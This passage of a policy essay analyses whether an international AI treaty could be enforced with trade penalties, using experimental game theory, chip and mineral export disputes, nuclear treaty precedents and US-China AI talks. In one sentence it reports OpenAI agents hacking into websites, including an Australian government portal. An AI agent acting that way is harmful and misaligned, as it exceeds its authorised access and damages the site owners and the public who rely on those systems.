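Open-weight models are harder still to block. Anyone can download and copy them and run them on their own computers, so there is no sale to stop or shipment to inspect. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Finke estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. An outsider cut off from members' models might therefore fall back on ones roughly seven months behind, provided it had enough chips to run them. That gap may matter a lot for cyber defence and much less for translation or customer service.

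The 2023 plan covers only civilian AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur in other countries' laws. A government that wants to stay out mainly for military reasons would lose nothing militarily from an AI import ban, but chip denial could still affect it because armed forces also need chips.

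### Retaliation with minerals

Disputes over chips have already led to retaliation. On 2 December 2024, the United States added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (CSIS 2025). The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Less than two weeks later, China announced rare earth controls that would also cover foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules cover chips made abroad. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year as part of a truce. The real Chinese government retaliated much faster than the players representing it in the CSIS climate game.

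Retaliation of this kind can cancel out chip denial. In the invented example, suppose one large outsider withholds minerals worth 3 points from every country that joins. A country that joins then gains chips worth 5 points, loses minerals worth 3 and gives up the 3 points it would have gained by staying out. If members use only chip denial, no country gains by joining any longer. If they combine it with the other trade penalties, the number of other countries that must join to make joining worthwhile rises from 9 to 11, which is again more than half.

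Much depends on China. If it stays out, it can withhold minerals from members and sell chips to other outsiders, which smaller outsiders couldn't do. If it joins, outsiders lose their most likely alternative chip supplier, and members no longer have to worry about losing its minerals. But denying China chips is unlikely to make it join while it is building its own chip industry, and no likely group of members could easily deny chips to the United States.

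The MIRI draft avoids this problem by having the United States and China lead the treaty from the start, which assumes that both would want it even without trade penalties. The penalties would then only need to bring in the remaining countries, which would be easier because most of them make no advanced chips and could not withhold minerals that members need.

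## Would states coordinate on an AI treaty with trade penalties?

Suppose that trade penalties are strong enough to give an AI treaty a tipping point. Governments would still have to get past it, which many groups of students failed to do in the 2022 experiment. That experiment suggests an argument about how to design the treaty:

1. If outsiders retaliate, members lose by penalising them until membership passes the tipping point. So penalties should wait until enough states have committed themselves to join.
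2. The treaty should enter into force at the tipping point. A lower threshold would strand its members in trade wars, and a higher one would let fewer states block it.
3. Governments will hesitate to adopt such a rule, because it appeals only to those who expect the penalties to change what others do.
4. Governments that start too early and fail will find the failure hard to repair.

Barrett and Dannenberg don't apply their results to AI, so applying them here is an extrapolation. Claims 1 and 2 come mainly from their theory, and claims 3 and 4 from how players behaved in their experiment.

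### Waiting for enough members

The low-gains results support waiting for a committed majority before linking. Groups that linked on a single player's vote earned less than they had before, while groups that linked with a committed majority earned the maximum from the start.

But in those successful groups, commitments and penalties began in the same round. If an AI treaty made members stop training powerful models years before it penalised outsiders who carried on, developers and data centres might move to the outsiders. The experiment left out this problem, which economists call leakage when polluting industries move this way. Barrett and Dannenberg expect leakage to make a small group of countries less willing to cooperate without a trade penalty, and more eager to have one. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by starting commitments and penalties on the same day.

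Waiting also matters less if the first members control something that outsiders can't replace, such as advanced chips, because the penalty of losing access doesn't depend on how many others join.

In the stronger version of the 2023 plan for certifying countries, the trade penalties start on a set date, however many countries have joined. If few had joined by then, the early members would have to restrict trade with most of the world. The Kigali Amendment avoids this by setting both a date and a minimum number of parties for its trade restrictions.

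### Which states have to join

Barrett and Dannenberg could set the majority at the tipping point because they had written the payoffs. They tried no other threshold. Treaty drafters would have to guess where the tipping point is, and could set the threshold too low or too high. With high gains from trade, a threshold of two players instead of three would leave both members with 7 points each, compared with 17 if nobody had joined, and the other three players would still do better by staying out. A threshold that is too high does no such damage, but it makes the treaty less likely to start. If each of five players has a 70 per cent chance of committing, the chance that at least three commit is 84 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for at least four and 17 per cent for all five.

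Counting members also makes sense only if they are alike, and a few states have most of the world's AI capacity. The linked game can allow for this. Let T be what a country would lose in trade wars with all its partners at once, s the share of T that comes from trade with members, and g what the country saves by ignoring the treaty (α − β in the earlier notation). Joining secures free trade with members, worth sT, and staying out secures free trade with outsiders, worth (1 − s)T. Joining therefore pays if sT − (1 − s)T > g, or

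s > 1/2 + g/(2T).

In the experiment g was 3 and T was 12 or 4, so s had to be above 62.5 or 87.5 per cent. These are the same tipping points as before, but as shares of each country's trade instead of numbers of countries. The next table uses 62.5 per cent and three invented countries.

| | Trade gains from the United States | From China | From others | When joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 10% | 20% | Once the United States has joined |
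| Country B | 40% | 40% | 20% | Only if both have joined |
| Country C | 10% | 70% | 20% | Once China has joined |

If the United States joins and China doesn't, A joins too. B stays out even if all its smaller partners join, because members would still account for only 60 per cent of its trade gains. C also stays out. The treaty would then stop growing with only some countries in it. If the countries were identical and outsiders retaliated, this outcome wouldn't be stable, and either all of them would join or none would.

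China is also trying to build an alternative. At the BRICS summit of emerging economies in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If the project succeeded, more countries would resemble C.

Nuclear treaties deal with unequal states by naming the ones that must ratify. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union plus 40 others, and entered into force in 1970. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires it from all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of those states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

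The AI proposals also focus more on which states should lead than on how many must join, and they generally give that role to the major powers. If the United States and China both joined, A, B and C would all want to follow. But a clause requiring both to join would give each a veto, as in the test-ban treaty.

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. The 2017 experiment gives this some support. Among the groups that had to play the 8-point game before voting, only those that had coordinated in it later chose it. Governments that have seen each other keep an easy promise may likewise be more willing to try a harder one. But an early stage that goes badly could put them off the rest.

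### Being ahead of a rival

The experiment paid players only for their own points, but governments may also care about being ahead of a rival. That concern could remove the equilibrium in which everyone joins, though it doesn't always.

With low gains from trade, each player gets 14 if all five join. If one leaves, she gets 13 and the other four get 11, so she loses a point but ends up 2 points ahead. She will leave if she values each point of lead at more than half a point of her own earnings. With high gains, a player who leaves drops from 22 to 13, while the other four drop only to 17. She ends up 4 points behind because she has a trade war with each of the other four, while each of them has one only with her. Caring about her position therefore gives her another reason to stay. In general, a lone outsider ends up ahead of the members only if α is larger than (b − c)(N − 2).

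A government may care less about earnings than about the military power that a lead in AI could bring. Suppose the only country still developing powerful AI gets an extra prize. A player with high gains from trade would leave the treaty only for a prize of more than 9 points, three times what she saves by free riding, while a player with low gains would leave for anything above 1 point. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting control over everyone else would value the prize at far more than 9 points, and no trade penalty would keep it in the treaty.

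How serious this is depends on why a government wants the lead. A government that mainly fears falling behind has no reason to race if a treaty holds its rival back, but one that wants to dominate would have to give up what it wants. American officials have given reasons of both kinds. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a fear that a treaty could in principle relieve. President Trump has also presented American leadership in AI as something to preserve for its own sake.

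### Hidden breaches and broken promises

A treaty can ease a government's fear of its rival only if the government can tell whether the rival is complying. In the laboratory, every player saw every card after each round. A country that trained a forbidden model in secret would keep both free trade and the benefits of cheating.

Suppose that all the others comply, and that a player who cheats has some chance of being caught at once and treated as an outsider for that round. With high gains from trade, she gets 22 if she complies, 25 if she cheats unnoticed and 13 if she is caught, so cheating is worse than complying when the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. With low gains, she gets 14, 17 and 13 respectively, and the chance has to be above 75 per cent. In general, the chance of detection must exceed g/T, where g is the gain from cheating unnoticed and T is the loss from being treated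 as an outsider. Inspectors can therefore miss most breaches and still deter cheating if the trade penalty is heavy enough.

Scher and colleagues point out that methods for finding secret violations do not stop a state that breaks the rules openly. For that case, they rely on denying the state technology and on enforcement, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

In the multilateral treatments, software forced players to keep their promises, but no software forces states to keep theirs. Barrett and Dannenberg respond that getting countries to join a treaty is harder than getting members to comply, a result from Barrett's earlier work comparing two models of treaties. The majority treatments also suggest that promises need less enforcement when the penalty for staying out is large.

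Arms control treaties give some idea of what these promises look like between rivals. Finke considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on frontier AI. It ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Russia suspended its participation in a later treaty, New START, and accused the United States of not complying. A government that wants to leave a treaty can justify this by accusing the other side of violations, which is harder when both sides trust the inspectors.

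### Push and pull between Washington and Beijing

Groups in the 2017 experiment seemed to need both poor results in the prisoners' dilemma and confidence in one another before they moved to the 8-point game. The talks between the United States and China offer a chance to look for both conditions. The following reading of those talks is interpretation, because leaders also use public statements to bargain and to please voters.

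In September 2026 the US and China discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

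Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

Some recent events could push governments towards stricter rules. Before the meeting, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* listed shared worries such as bioweapons and out-of-control AI agents, including OpenAI agents that had hacked into websites, one of them an Australian government portal. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said international frameworks were overdue. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together on AI safety risks and keep the technology under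 human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump said at the same summit that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. He sounds like the players in the experiment who were fairly content with their current game and were less likely to vote to change it.

There is less sign of a pull towards cooperation. On 10 November Bessent described plans to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release. In the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce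 ministries objected. Xi's support for cooperation isn't clear evidence of trust either, because a country that is behind gains from rules that hold back the leader, whether or not it expects to follow them itself.

So far the two governments have cooperated where they give up little. Each side benefits if the other reports a dangerous incident, and sharing a warning gives up much less of an advantage than halting training would. Under the human-control agreement they could give up more, since waiting for a person to decide may slow an army down, but neither side has to prove compliance. The two governments have discussed AI in their trade talks, but neither has made free trade depend on AI rules.

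### When the danger is uncertain

A shared danger can sometimes lead states to cooperate without a trade penalty. Suppose each of five states would lose 20 points in a disaster and must give up 3 points to help prevent it. If everyone knows that the disaster will happen unless all five contribute, a state that holds back when the others contribute saves 3 points but loses 20. The game then has a tipping point without any penalty. But suppose nobody knows how much effort is enough, and each contribution lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. Contributing then saves a state 2 points on average, less than the 3 it gives up, so the states are back in a prisoners' dilemma, even though all would be better off if all contributed.

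Barrett and Dannenberg tested their theory of collective action in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The theory predicts that collective action should succeed when uncertainty about the tipping point is below a dividing line and fail when it is above. Players' behaviour was highly sensitive to which side of the line they were on.

That experiment concerned a danger in nature rather than the number of members a treaty needs. But it suggests that alarm about AI won't be enough to make governments cooperate if they disagree about how capable a model has to be before it becomes catastrophic. A channel for honestly reporting AI incidents could help by giving both sides the same evidence of where the danger begins. If the evidence remained vague or pointed to a distant danger, governments would still have reason to leave the sacrifices to others,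 and a trade penalty would still be useful.

### Repairing a failed attempt

Unilateral groups recovered from only 3 of their 18 failures, which supports claim 4. Recovery was difficult partly because the voting rule let one player keep the whole group linked, whereas a government could lift its own tariff. But after a trade war, governments might not regain their full gains from trade at once.

A treaty that falls short of its entry-into-force threshold starts no trade war, so governments can go on collecting signatures. Most of the multilateral groups that did not link at the first vote linked later. Claim 4 therefore applies to penalties that start too early, not to treaties that start late. But a treaty can remain short of its threshold for decades, as the test-ban treaty has.

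Governments may also have fewer chances to agree than the players, who voted four times with the same payoffs each time. A government that waited for a second chance at an AI treaty could find that outsiders had built their own chips, or that a rival had gained a lead too valuable to give up. Half of the multilateral groups with high gains failed to coordinate on the first vote, which matters if governments can expect only one or two good opportunities.

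### The case for starting early

The same data also support an argument against waiting, since unilateral groups with high gains from trade earned about as much overall as multilateral groups and started linking sooner.

Earnings understate the advantage of an early start because they subtract the cost of trade wars. A government worried about a danger in the next few years may care more about how many states are contributing now. The next table shows the share of all players who contributed after each vote, whether or not their group had linked, calculated from the working paper's averages.

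| Share of players contributing after each vote | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gains, unilateral | 75% | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| High gains, multilateral | 65% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| Low gains, unilateral | 58% | 59% | 57% | 59% |
| Low gains, multilateral | 54% | 69% | 73% | 81% |

After the first vote, more players contributed under the unilateral rule than under the multilateral rule, whether gains were high or low. By the second vote, the multilateral groups had caught up when gains were high and moved ahead when gains were low. With only 20 groups in each treatment, the first-vote gaps of 10 and 4 percentage points could be due to chance. If they are real, they favour starting early when the danger is near and the penalty is strong.

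Starting early also requires less agreement. Nordhaus thought that a climate club might grow from the bottom up or from a "grand Bretton-Woods-type conference", like the one that designed the postwar monetary system in 1944. Trump opposes any global regulation of AI, so such a conference looks unlikely for now, but a few governments could still begin on their own.

Whether states should coordinate on such a treaty depends partly on how the public good works. In the laboratory, each contribution gave every player 2 points, so four contributors protected a group nearly as well as five. AI safety standards may work this way, since each country that regulates its developers removes some of the risk. But one country that ignored a halt on superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint. For a halt, whether everyone contributes matters more than the share of players who do, and the multilateral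 groups did better on that measure even with high gains.

Whether early trade penalties would work also depends on T/g, the ratio of the trade a country would lose by staying out to what it would save. That ratio was 4 in the high-gains game, where linking trade to the treaty early did well, and about 1.3 in the low-gains game, where it did badly. A country with no frontier AI company would give up little by adopting safety standards, so its ratio could easily be above 4, and a few large importers might bring it in by acting first. The ratio is probably much lower for the United States and China, especially if the treaty would halt AI development. Early penalties from a handful of smaller states would be unlikely to bring in either country and could provoke both into retaliating.
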